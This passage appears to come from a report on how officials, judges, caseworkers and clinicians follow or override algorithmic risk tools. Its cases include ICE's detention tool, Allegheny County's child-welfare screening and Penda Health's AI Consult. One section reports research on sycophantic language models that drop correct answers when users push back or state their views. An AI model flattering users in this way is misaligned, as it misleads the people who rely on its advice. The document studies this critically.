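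The civil servants did the opposite of what the theory predicted. They were significantly less likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch surname: about 30 people did so, compared with 50 when the teacher did not. They were also less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow consultants.

The most likely reason is a scandal that had brought down the Dutch government a month earlier. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag risky-looking applications for childcare benefits, and nationality was one of its features. Staff checked the flagged applications by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

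A third of the civil servants mentioned this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant reluctance to follow one. Both findings support the scandal as an explanation. But the civil servants may also have been careful about how they appeared, since a panel linked to the government had invited them. The experiment cannot show whether officials had become fairer or more cautious when answering surveys, or how long either change would last.

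The scandal is a plausible example of people accepting advice because it fitted a stereotype, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc present it as one. It doesn't prove the point, though. Because the algorithm itself used nationality, officials would have seen a disproportionate number of foreign families even if they had treated every flagged file alike. To show selective adherence, one would have to compare how they handled equally risky files from Dutch families. It does show that having people check the flags was not enough to protect anyone. (Kentucky's judges offer some evidence from real decisions, since they accepted low risk scores more readily for white defendants than for black ones.)

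Prior views can also come from professional judgement, which Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied in *‘Just like I thought’*. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three imaginary crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to block the suspects' escape, and the officer then chose between them. Interviews with other officers had established which place most police would choose. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually leave in fast cars by the motorway, so the obvious choice was the spot near it.

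Officers rated their trust in the advice at about 5.3 out of 7 on average when it matched this professional judgement, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it didn't. The more they trusted the advice, the more likely they were to follow it. Adding a reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway, made no significant difference, but each reason was only a sentence or two long and the sample may have been too small to detect a small effect.

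Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted recommendations more when they confirmed what the officers already thought. But the gap averaged less than half a point, and even unwelcome advice scored well above the middle of the scale, so their conclusion that officers trust only confirming recommendations is too strong. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) similarly reported that psychologists who received an AI system's advice on triage (how urgently a patient needs care) trusted and accepted recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

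### When it is reasonable to doubt unwelcome advice

None of this yet shows that the officers or the psychologists made a mistake. People wearing coats in a room should doubt a new thermometer that reads 45°C. Likewise, an officer with good reason to expect the robbers on the motorway has some reason to doubt a system that sends her elsewhere.

Suppose she is 90% sure about the motorway. She has never used the system and thinks it is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). It then recommends the other road.

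1. A good system would contradict her with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The first part covers cases where she is right and it is wrong, and the second covers the reverse.
2. A useless system would contradict her half the time.
3. So the probability that the system is good falls from 50% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5), or 26%.
4. Had it agreed with her, the same calculation would have raised that probability to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5), or 62%.

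She now trusts the system much more when it agrees with her than when it doesn't, and her reasoning is sound. So a gap in trust like the one among the Dutch police is not in itself evidence of bias.

But the contradiction should also lower her confidence in the motorway from 90% to 79%. She would still go there. If she already knew that the system was right 90% of the time, her confidence should fall to 50%, because she and the system would be equally reliable and disagree. Someone who remains 90% sure in either case has treated the advice as worthless without a reason.

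The argument also holds only if her 90% confidence is justified. An officer who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time will reject too much good advice, and each rejection will seem reasonable to her.

Outcomes are the best way to distinguish reasonable doubt from bias, if the organisation recorded people's judgements before they saw the advice. A caseworker who rejects the tool's advice 380 times is using her judgement well if she turns out to be right in 240 of those cases, but not if she is right in only 140, however good her reasons sounded. The police experiment had no outcomes to check because the robbers were imaginary, so there was no right answer about which road they took.

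Researchers can also vary a detail that should not matter, such as a teacher's surname. A school board can't judge how well someone teaches from their surname, so if people act on a score of 4 for one surname but not for another, they can't defend the difference as reasonable doubt about the score. The surname experiments therefore come closer to isolating bias than the police experiment does, although their effects were weaker and ran in opposite directions.

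A third sign is uneven checking. Suppose a caseworker receives 1,000 scores, half of them unwelcome, and one score in ten rests on a faulty record. She investigates only the unwelcome scores, finds 50 errors and overrides those scores for good reason, but the 50 errors among the scores she liked remain. Anyone who reviews her overrides one at a time will approve them all and miss her bias, which shows up only in the scores she never checked.

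Trust in a system should depend on its track record. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) in which ordinary people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. An algorithm's prediction didn't significantly change their decisions, even when they received feedback about its high accuracy or were paid for correct answers. Doubting an unfamiliar system is sensible at first but harder to defend once people have seen good evidence that it works.

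### How US immigration officials changed their tool

Individuals can ignore advice they dislike, but an organisation that owns the tool can also alter it until it stops giving that advice. The best-documented example is the Risk Classification Assessment, which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to help decide whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules and traced how they changed.

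ICE began testing the tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. It has guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year. The tool combines criminal and immigration records with answers from an interview, and rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It originally used these two ratings to make one of four recommendations: release the person, detain them with the possibility of bond (a sum of money that secures their release until the case ends), detain them without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor.

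An officer then recorded whether he agreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. Anyone who departed from the recommendation had to explain why, which was close to a presumptive rule. But ICE told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with their local office's existing detention policy, so from the start it had less influence than the formal procedure suggested.

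The Obama administration hoped the tool would make detention decisions less harsh, but many officers resisted. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers and supervisors objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. Koulish and Calvo describe officials repeatedly adding, removing and reweighting items to reduce these objections.

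The clearest evidence is a memo about new scoring rules that ICE headquarters sent to field offices in January 2014. According to Evans and Koulish, headquarters wrote that the changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated", and predicted that supervisors would need to override the tool less often.

This affected people with minor traffic offences. Each offence in the past five years added 2 points to the public safety score. Until January 2014, a score of 4 counted as low risk, so a person with two such offences and a low risk of absconding would be recommended for release. The new rules made 4 points a medium risk, which left the decision to a supervisor. In February 2015, ICE stopped counting most traffic offences, and the same person became low risk again without having done anything different.

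Not every change in 2014 favoured detention. ICE gave more weight to family and community ties, treated petty theft and illegal re-entry as less serious, and softened some of the recommendations for people who posed little danger to the public but might abscond. The agency was adjusting its tool towards what supervisors were already doing, whether that made it harsher or more lenient.

| Risk to public safety | Risk of absconding | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
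|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

(These are the usual recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.)

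Moving a group from "release" to "supervisor decides" reduces overrides even if nobody behaves differently. In an invented example, the tool recommends release for 100 people and supervisors detain 60 of them, which creates 60 overrides, each with a written reason. If ICE relabels all 100 as medium risk, the tool leaves the decision to supervisors, who can detain the same 60 people without an override or a written reason. Evans and Koulish point out that the 2014 changes had this effect on the records. An agency that looked only at its override rate would think its tool had improved.

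The changes of February 2015 had a different purpose. The administration had announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had entered the country illegally after 1 January 2014. ICE gave those people 14 points for risk of absconding, and 9 were enough for a high rating. It stopped counting most of the signs of that risk it had used before, such as a history of absconding, and removed the recommendation of bond. A government may prioritise recent arrivals, but they are not necessarily likely to miss a hearing. A supervisor who read "high flight risk" on the screen would reasonably have thought that the rating measured that likelihood.

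In June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool could now only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) examined 33,413 cases from the New York area between 2013 and 2019. They found that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the change, and argue that this dissent led to the new version. The order of events is consistent with their argument, although a new government that wanted more detention could have caused both.

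Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the tool still affected decisions, even though by then it recommended only what officers already wanted. He used the suddenness of the June 2017 change to estimate its effect, and concluded that the change cut releases by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers kept following recommendations to detain almost as often as before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who departed from one and ordered a release.

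The estimate would also include the effect of any other instructions ICE gave officers at the same time to release fewer people. But it suggests that fitting a tool to its users' views can still change what they do. Some officers had presumably been releasing people because the tool recommended it, or because the recommendation protected them if something went wrong. After June 2017, every officer who ordered a release did so without that protection, and often had to explain why they had departed from the tool as well. This resembles the case of the officer who accepted only advice to detain, except that ICE had built the one-sidedness into the software.

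The change also led to a lawsuit. US law lets ICE detain many people at its discretion, but the regulations require it to consider each person individually. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), detained immigrants argued that ICE's New York office had stopped doing so and was refusing to release almost anyone. They relied on ICE's own data, which showed that between 2013 and June 2017 the office had released about 47% of the people the tool rated as low risk, and afterwards about 3%. That fall is much steeper than the one Hausman found, but it covers only low-risk people at one office and includes the effects of everything else that changed in 2017.

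ICE denied that it had a policy against release, said its officers still considered each case, and argued that the court had no power to review such decisions. Judge Alvin Hellerstein disagreed, found that the immigrants were likely to win, and ordered the office to stop applying the policy while the case went on. Although every case had a tool, an officer and a supervisor, he was not persuaded that anyone was making individual decisions.

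ICE was no more forthcoming about how the tool worked. When Evans and Koulish and their colleagues asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security said it had no such records. They sued, and a settlement eventually produced more than 1,700 pages of documents. They had also asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and the later changes to them, but received nothing that explained either.

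### Fitting a tool to outcomes or to preferences

A tool that staff often override may well need changing, because they might have noticed something its designers missed. Evans and Koulish accept that there is nothing inherently wrong with adapting a scoring system. But it matters whether the organisation bases the changes on what happened to people or on what staff wanted to do with them.

ICE could have recalibrated the tool to outcomes by finding out how many people with two recent traffic offences went on to miss a hearing or commit a serious crime after release. If the tool's estimate was 5% and the true figure was 20%, raising their score would make the tool more accurate. Instead, ICE appears to have looked at how often supervisors detained people with criminal records and to have raised the scores accordingly. According to Evans and Koulish, the documents contain no evidence that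 people rated as low risk had been released and then committed new crimes.

Suppose the employer of the caseworker with 1,000 grant applications keeps adjusting the tool until it always agrees with her. Adherence rises from 62% to 100%, but the tool's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The tool can no longer correct her in the 240 cases where it could have done so before, and there are no disagreements left to reveal the problem.

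Staff preferences also change for reasons unrelated to risk. Koulish and Calvo found that ICE officers dissented from the tool 30% of the time before a fall to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Their dissent rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% before the 2016 election, in which their union endorsed Donald Trump. ICE did not change the tool's version during either period. Changes in the mix of cases may explain part of these shifts, and some of the earlier fall may reflect officers getting used to the system. But if ICE had refitted the tool to match its officers in both years, it would have ended up with two different definitions of risk.

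In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple statistical models that copied how individual clinicians diagnosed patients, and found that the models were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians. A model applies a person's usual approach every time, without lapses caused by tiredness or distraction. This removes random mistakes but keeps any consistent bias. If supervisors are harsher than the risk justifies, a model of their decisions will be consistently too harsh.

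Recalibrating the scores to outcomes is hard because ICE can't observe whether a detained person would have come to a hearing. But it could have compared lenient officers and offices with strict ones, much as the bail researchers did with judges, or kept calculating the old scores in the background to see which version predicted better.

Supervisors may also accept the tool's forecast and disagree only about the threshold, for example if they think even a 5% chance of missing a hearing justifies detention. ICE's method mixed disagreement about the threshold with disagreement about the forecast, because relabelling a low risk as medium lowers the threshold for detention while appearing to report a new fact about the person.

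### Language models that agree too readily

ICE took several years and many versions to bring its tool closer to its officers' views. A language model may shift toward a user's view within a single conversation if the user mentions what they think.

Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that they often changed correct answers when users challenged them. Human raters also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had become too flattering, and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. Those models are now old, and an organisation would have to test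 for itself how readily a current one gives way to users.

Suppose the caseworker replaces her tool with a language model that is also right in 80% of cases when she hasn't told it her view. She begins each question by saying what she thinks, and in three-quarters of the cases where it would have disagreed, it agrees with her instead. The number of her decisions it supports rises from 620 to 905, but she is right in only 665 of them, or 73%, compared with 90% when the advice was independent. Telling it her opinion lowers its accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. She may never notice, because it can give a fluent explanation for whichever answer she prefers.

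She can get nearly the same result from a model that doesn't flatter her. A points table returns the same score for the same facts, but a language model may answer differently when someone repeats or rewords a question. Suppose she never states her view, but asks up to three times and stops as soon as she gets the answer she expected. Suppose also that each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right.

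- When she is right, the model supports her at least once with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.
- When she is wrong, it supports her at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

When she is wrong, a single answer would have supported her only 20% of the time. Over 1,000 cases she now collects support for about 840 decisions, of which 83% are right. Real answers from one model are less independent than this example assumes, so asking again would probably gain her less support. But if she saves only the last answer to the file, nobody else can tell how many times she asked. To find out, an organisation would also have to keep the earlier answers and her exact questions.

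## What happened where staff were free to override the tool?

Staff who are free to override a tool often do. Call workers in Pennsylvania declined to investigate about a third of the reports their software flagged most strongly, and doctors in Tennessee turned down about three-quarters of the recommendations based on a blood-clot model. Those rates don't show whether anyone was worse off, because some of the rejected advice may have been bad. To find out, researchers had to look at which advice staff rejected and what happened next.

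### High scores and wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The county's account of the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology developed it, and that the county wants it to support professional judgement, not replace it.

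*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the version that the county launched. For each child in a report, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would later place the child outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The software converted both into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child. If a child's placement score reached 18, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

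The tool changed which reports the county investigated, but not how many. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the 19 months before the launch with the 17 months after it, leaving out reports that the law required the county to investigate. Workers chose to investigate about 45% of the rest in both periods, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had staff for. But among reports whose correct score would have earned the "mandatory" label, they chose to investigate 71% after the launch, up from 58% before. Some of that rise may have come from the nuisance of asking a supervisor to override the label, and not from the score itself.

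A fault in the live system made database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. Most scores were off by little or nothing. The county disclosed the fault, which is unusual. De-Arteaga and colleagues then recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the original and the corrected scores.

| What the worker saw | What the worker should have seen | Share screened in |
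|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | With or without the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |

When a score of 11–15 was too low, workers were about twice as likely to send someone to investigate as when it was correct or too high. They seem to have been right, because after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

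The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could still hear what the caller said and look up the correct figures in the family's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. Someone who works that way will often reach the same decision whatever the score. People hired since 2016 have never done the job without the tool, so they might catch fewer errors.

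Even the experienced workers caught only some of the wrongly labelled reports. More than half of these reports still led to an investigation, although some would have done so without the label. Outside the highest scores, workers also corrected scores that were too high much less than scores that were too low. As a result, a database fault could lead to a social worker visiting a family.

The tool's effect on children is less clear. After the launch, the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%, which suggests slightly better targeting. But the same agency decides whether to open a case, so the increase doesn't show that fewer children came to harm.

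### Overrides and racial disparities

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in Allegheny County and interviewed call workers. The share of Black children screened in was 9 percentage points higher than the share of white children, but the gap would have been 20 points if the tool had decided alone. Workers said they considered a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

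This doesn't mean that introducing the tool narrowed the gap, because the county never let the tool decide alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the periods before and after the launch and found that the screen-in rate had fallen slightly for Black children and risen slightly for white children. So the tool seems to have made little difference to disparities, but it could have made them considerably worse if the county had required workers to follow it. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and Cheng and colleagues' findings on accuracy were less clear-cut.

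Workers also have a reason to treat the score as incomplete. The county's website describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. An Associated Press investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished describes it as the risk that a child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation. The risk of harm and the risk of entering foster care can differ, because foster care depends partly on what the agency and the courts decide. A family the authorities have watched closely for years may score high partly for that reason.

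Child welfare workers have made a similar complaint about such tools. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on historical data and particular risk factors, and lacked context. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score, though Wildeman found no principled resistance to using the tool. Their criticisms may well be correct, but managers would have to check whether caseworkers also raise them about scores they agree with.

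Allegheny County's website still describes the tool as in use, but the tool has attracted legal attention. An Associated Press story carried by WESA (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was interested in it. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, had complained to the department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes such tools, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who allege that the county's agency took their child because of their disabilities. The lawsuit is against people rather than the software, but NCCPR expects the tool to feature in the case. The court may then have to decide how much a score influenced workers who were free to ignore it.

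### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

Kentucky had been scoring defendants' risk for years before a 2011 law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the score when setting bail. The law also made release without a money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, which could be brief.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) evaluated the law using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Some defendants now released without a bond would presumably have paid one and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Most of the change wore off over the next few years as judges drifted back towards their old habits.

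Supporters of these tools had hoped for many more releases without more crime. Kentucky achieved neither, but its experience can't show what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations consistently. It does show that people may not follow a legal default for long if they can easily override it. An evaluation that stopped after six months would have been much more favourable.

The law may also have affected Black and white defendants differently. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that the racial gap widened after the law took effect. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional differences in trends.

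The two results are partly compatible. Adjusting for regional trends would remove much of a gap that arises because whiter counties took the advice more often, but not one that arises because the same judge treats two moderate-risk defendants differently, so some of the disagreement remains. Albright's second finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on overrides as a safeguard. In Allegheny County, workers' discretion produced a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have, but in Kentucky judges seem to have used theirs to deny some Black defendants the benefit of a lenient score.

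Virginia's judges use risk scores later in the process, at sentencing. The state's sentencing commission built a points-based tool to identify people convicted of nonviolent offences who were unlikely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. It went into use across the state in the early 2000s, and judges remained free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give people with low scores shorter sentences than before and people with high scores longer ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

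Stevenson and Doleac trace part of this to the treatment of young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so a 19-year-old tends to get a high risk score. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants, because they consider a teenager less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Judges using the tool systematically gave young people lighter sentences than their scores suggested, and so lost much of the predictive benefit it could have provided.

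A judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that a long sentence would be unjust. It would be odd to call that algorithm aversion. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such conflicts between risk and fairness may have led earlier researchers to overestimate how badly judges predict. This objection applies less to the study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

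Nobody has established why the scores lost influence in both states. Judges may have reverted to habit, or they may have seen released defendants reoffend and become more cautious. They also rarely learn what the people they locked up would have done if released, so they get little evidence that would lead them to trust even a good tool.

### The blood-clot trial

Hospitals can test a tool more rigorously than courts usually can, by showing doctors its advice for a randomly chosen group of patients. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this with a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children. The model calculates each patient's risk daily from the hospital's records.

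*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial covering 17,427 hospital stays. In half of them, doctors gave their usual care. In the other half, a haematologist (a blood specialist) reviewed the patient's records if a model's predicted risk of a blood clot reached 2.5%. If preventive blood thinners looked suitable, the haematologist recommended them to the treating doctors in person or by phone. The doctors didn't see the model's score, so they were accepting or rejecting a colleague's advice, which the model had prompted.

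Doctors followed 74 of 287 recommendations (25.8%). Clots developed in 77 stays in the intervention group and 58 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The model predicted well in the control group, flagging 86% of the patients who developed clots and only about 10% of the others. Walker and colleagues concluded that the trial failed mainly because doctors declined the advice.

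Low adherence certainly can hide a benefit. Let e be the proportion of clots that the advice prevents when doctors follow it, and a the share of advice they follow. If the patients whose doctors decline are at the same risk as the others and get no benefit, then:

Measured reduction = a × e

The researchers designed the trial to detect a 40% fall in clots, from 10 per 1,000 stays to about 6. Suppose the advice would prevent 40% of clots if followed, but doctors follow only a quarter of it.

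1. The measured reduction is 0.25 × 40% = 10%, so the rate falls from 10 per 1,000 to 9.
2. The trial now has to detect a difference of 1 per 1,000 instead of 4.
3. Random variation in the result shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. To detect a difference a quarter as large, the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many patients.

| Share of advice followed | Measured cut in clots | Clots per 1,000 stays | Patients needed, compared with full adherence |
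|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 6 | 1 time |
| 50% | 20% | 8 | 4 times |
| 25% | 10% | 9 | 16 times |
| 10% | 4% | 9.6 | 100 times |

A trial planned for 15,000 stays would need about 240,000, roughly 16 times as many. (The exact multiple is nearer 19, because a group with 9 clots per 1,000 varies slightly more by chance than a group with 6.) A hospital that discards a tool after a test finds no effect may be losing something useful if its staff mostly ignored the tool during the test.

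In Nashville, though, low adherence does not seem to have been the main problem. Only 16 of the 77 clots in the intervention group occurred in patients for whom a haematologist had recommended treatment. Doctors had followed the advice in 7 of those cases and declined it in 9. If they had followed it in those 9 as well, and treatment had prevented 40% of the clots in those cases, there would have been about 4 fewer clots, leaving 73 compared with 58 in the control group.

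Another 55 clots occurred in patients the model had flagged but for whom the haematologists made no recommendation. They didn't review patients at weekends or on holidays, so 484 of the 974 flagged stays went without a review. They also ruled out blood thinners in 203 more, for reasons such as kidney trouble or a high risk of bleeding. The remaining 6 clots were in patients the model never flagged. Reviewing patients seven days a week might have achieved more than persuading reluctant doctors.

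Clots developed in 9.5% of patients whose doctors followed the advice and 4.2% of those whose doctors didn't. This doesn't show that the advice was harmful, because doctors may have been readier to treat the children who looked most likely to get a clot. After Walker and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk, there was no clear difference between the groups, though there were too few clots to make one likely.

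The doctors' refusals may also have been reasonable. Some patients were about to go home, and others were about to have a central line removed, a catheter that is a major cause of clots. Many doctors feared bleeding. Walker and colleagues reply that none of the 74 treated patients had a major bleed and that earlier research also found serious bleeding unlikely. But their trial offers limited reassurance, because zero cases among 74 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 4%. If patients have a 5% risk of a clot and treatment cuts that by 40%, it prevents only 2 clots per 100 patients.

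The evidence that the treatment works in children was also weak. Faustino and Raffini (2017), in *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children*, note that randomised trials in children had not shown that drugs prevent clots related to central lines, although such drugs work in some groups of adults. *Prediction models for venous thromboembolism in pediatric patients*, a more recent review protocol, still describes a lack of consensus.

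### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had more success getting staff to act on a tool's advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on a language model from OpenAI, and the two organisations then studied it together.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool changed. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. From January 2025, the software checked the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished a section. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could choose to read. A red alert popped up for a serious concern, and the clinician had to acknowledge it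 before continuing. They could then change the decision or leave it as it was.

Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in the background with its alerts hidden. This let Penda estimate how much the tool influenced clinicians, as well as how often they followed its advice. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the software's last check of some part of the visit still raised a serious concern.

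At first, the tool had very little influence on clinicians, even though Penda's reviewers thought its alerts were generally good. About 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Without a comparison group of clinicians who couldn't see them, Penda might have credited the tool with every visit that ended without a red alert.

So Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic demonstrated how they used it and coached others individually. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved someone's care, and praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Each clinician also saw how their own left-in-red rate ranked against their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was too late to act on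 an alert, so Penda taught them to write them during the visit. By the end, clinicians with the tool left 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% for those without it.

Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the records without knowing who had used the tool. The table gives the reduction in each type of error among clinicians who had the tool, compared with those who didn't.

| Type of error | First month, with initial training only | Next seven weeks, with active support |
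|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from zero. Active support probably helped, but Penda didn't randomise it. Over the same months, engineers made the tool faster and cut unhelpful alerts, and clinicians had more time to get used to it. The coaching also didn't reach everyone, and the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

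A target such as the left-in-red rate makes sense only if the red alerts are usually right. The red treatment alerts mostly were, as the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the alert stayed red, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. For the choice of tests, the colour made almost no difference, and the error rate was about 30% for all three. A clinician who ignored red alerts about tests would have looked bad in Penda's rankings without obviously giving worse care. Clinicians could also clear some alerts by writing fuller notes, and the physicians judged only the records, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

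OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Patients' own reports are a rough check, although most patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Of those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, funded by the Gates Foundation. This time nobody added incentives or pressure to use the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged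 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a mistake. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The panel rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records more highly when clinicians had the tool.

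The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, an ambitious target given that clinicians fully followed the advice a fifth of the time. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool already. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with access to the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If that learning lasted, it would have made the trial's two groups more alike.

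A two-week follow-up would also miss some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says the tool helped her detect an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect, but it might not have caused any visible problems within 14 days if she had sent the child home.

### Clearance prices at Zara

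Outcomes are easier to measure in retail because the company can measure them in revenue. At the end of each season, Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, has to decide how far to cut the prices of unsold clothes. Working with Zara, Felipe Caro and Jérémie Gallien developed a model that forecasts demand and recommends markdowns. They reported in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (2012) that a field test in Belgium and Ireland had raised clearance revenue by about 6%.

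Zara then offered the recommendations to its pricing managers, who could still set their own prices. In *Believing in Analytics* (2023), Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the managers' decisions over seven clearance campaigns. Managers followed the recommendations more often, and set prices closer to them, when the model predicted that a product would sell out before the campaign ended. They could easily see how much stock was left and how fast it was selling, but the effect of a price on total revenue was harder to see.

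An invented example shows how overriding the tool can lose money. A shop has 100 coats left. At €40 it would sell 60 and take €2,400, and at €20 it would sell all 100 and take €2,000. The tool recommends €40. The manager doesn't want to be left with 40 unsold coats, so she overrides the recommendation and sets the price at €20. She feels vindicated when every coat sells, but the shop has taken €400 less than it would have at €40.

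Managers of Zara's own stores departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, while managers of franchised stores showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Time pressure therefore does not always lead to automation bias, where people accept whatever the software suggests. A busy manager may instead fall back on a familiar rule of thumb, such as cutting the price of whatever is piling up.

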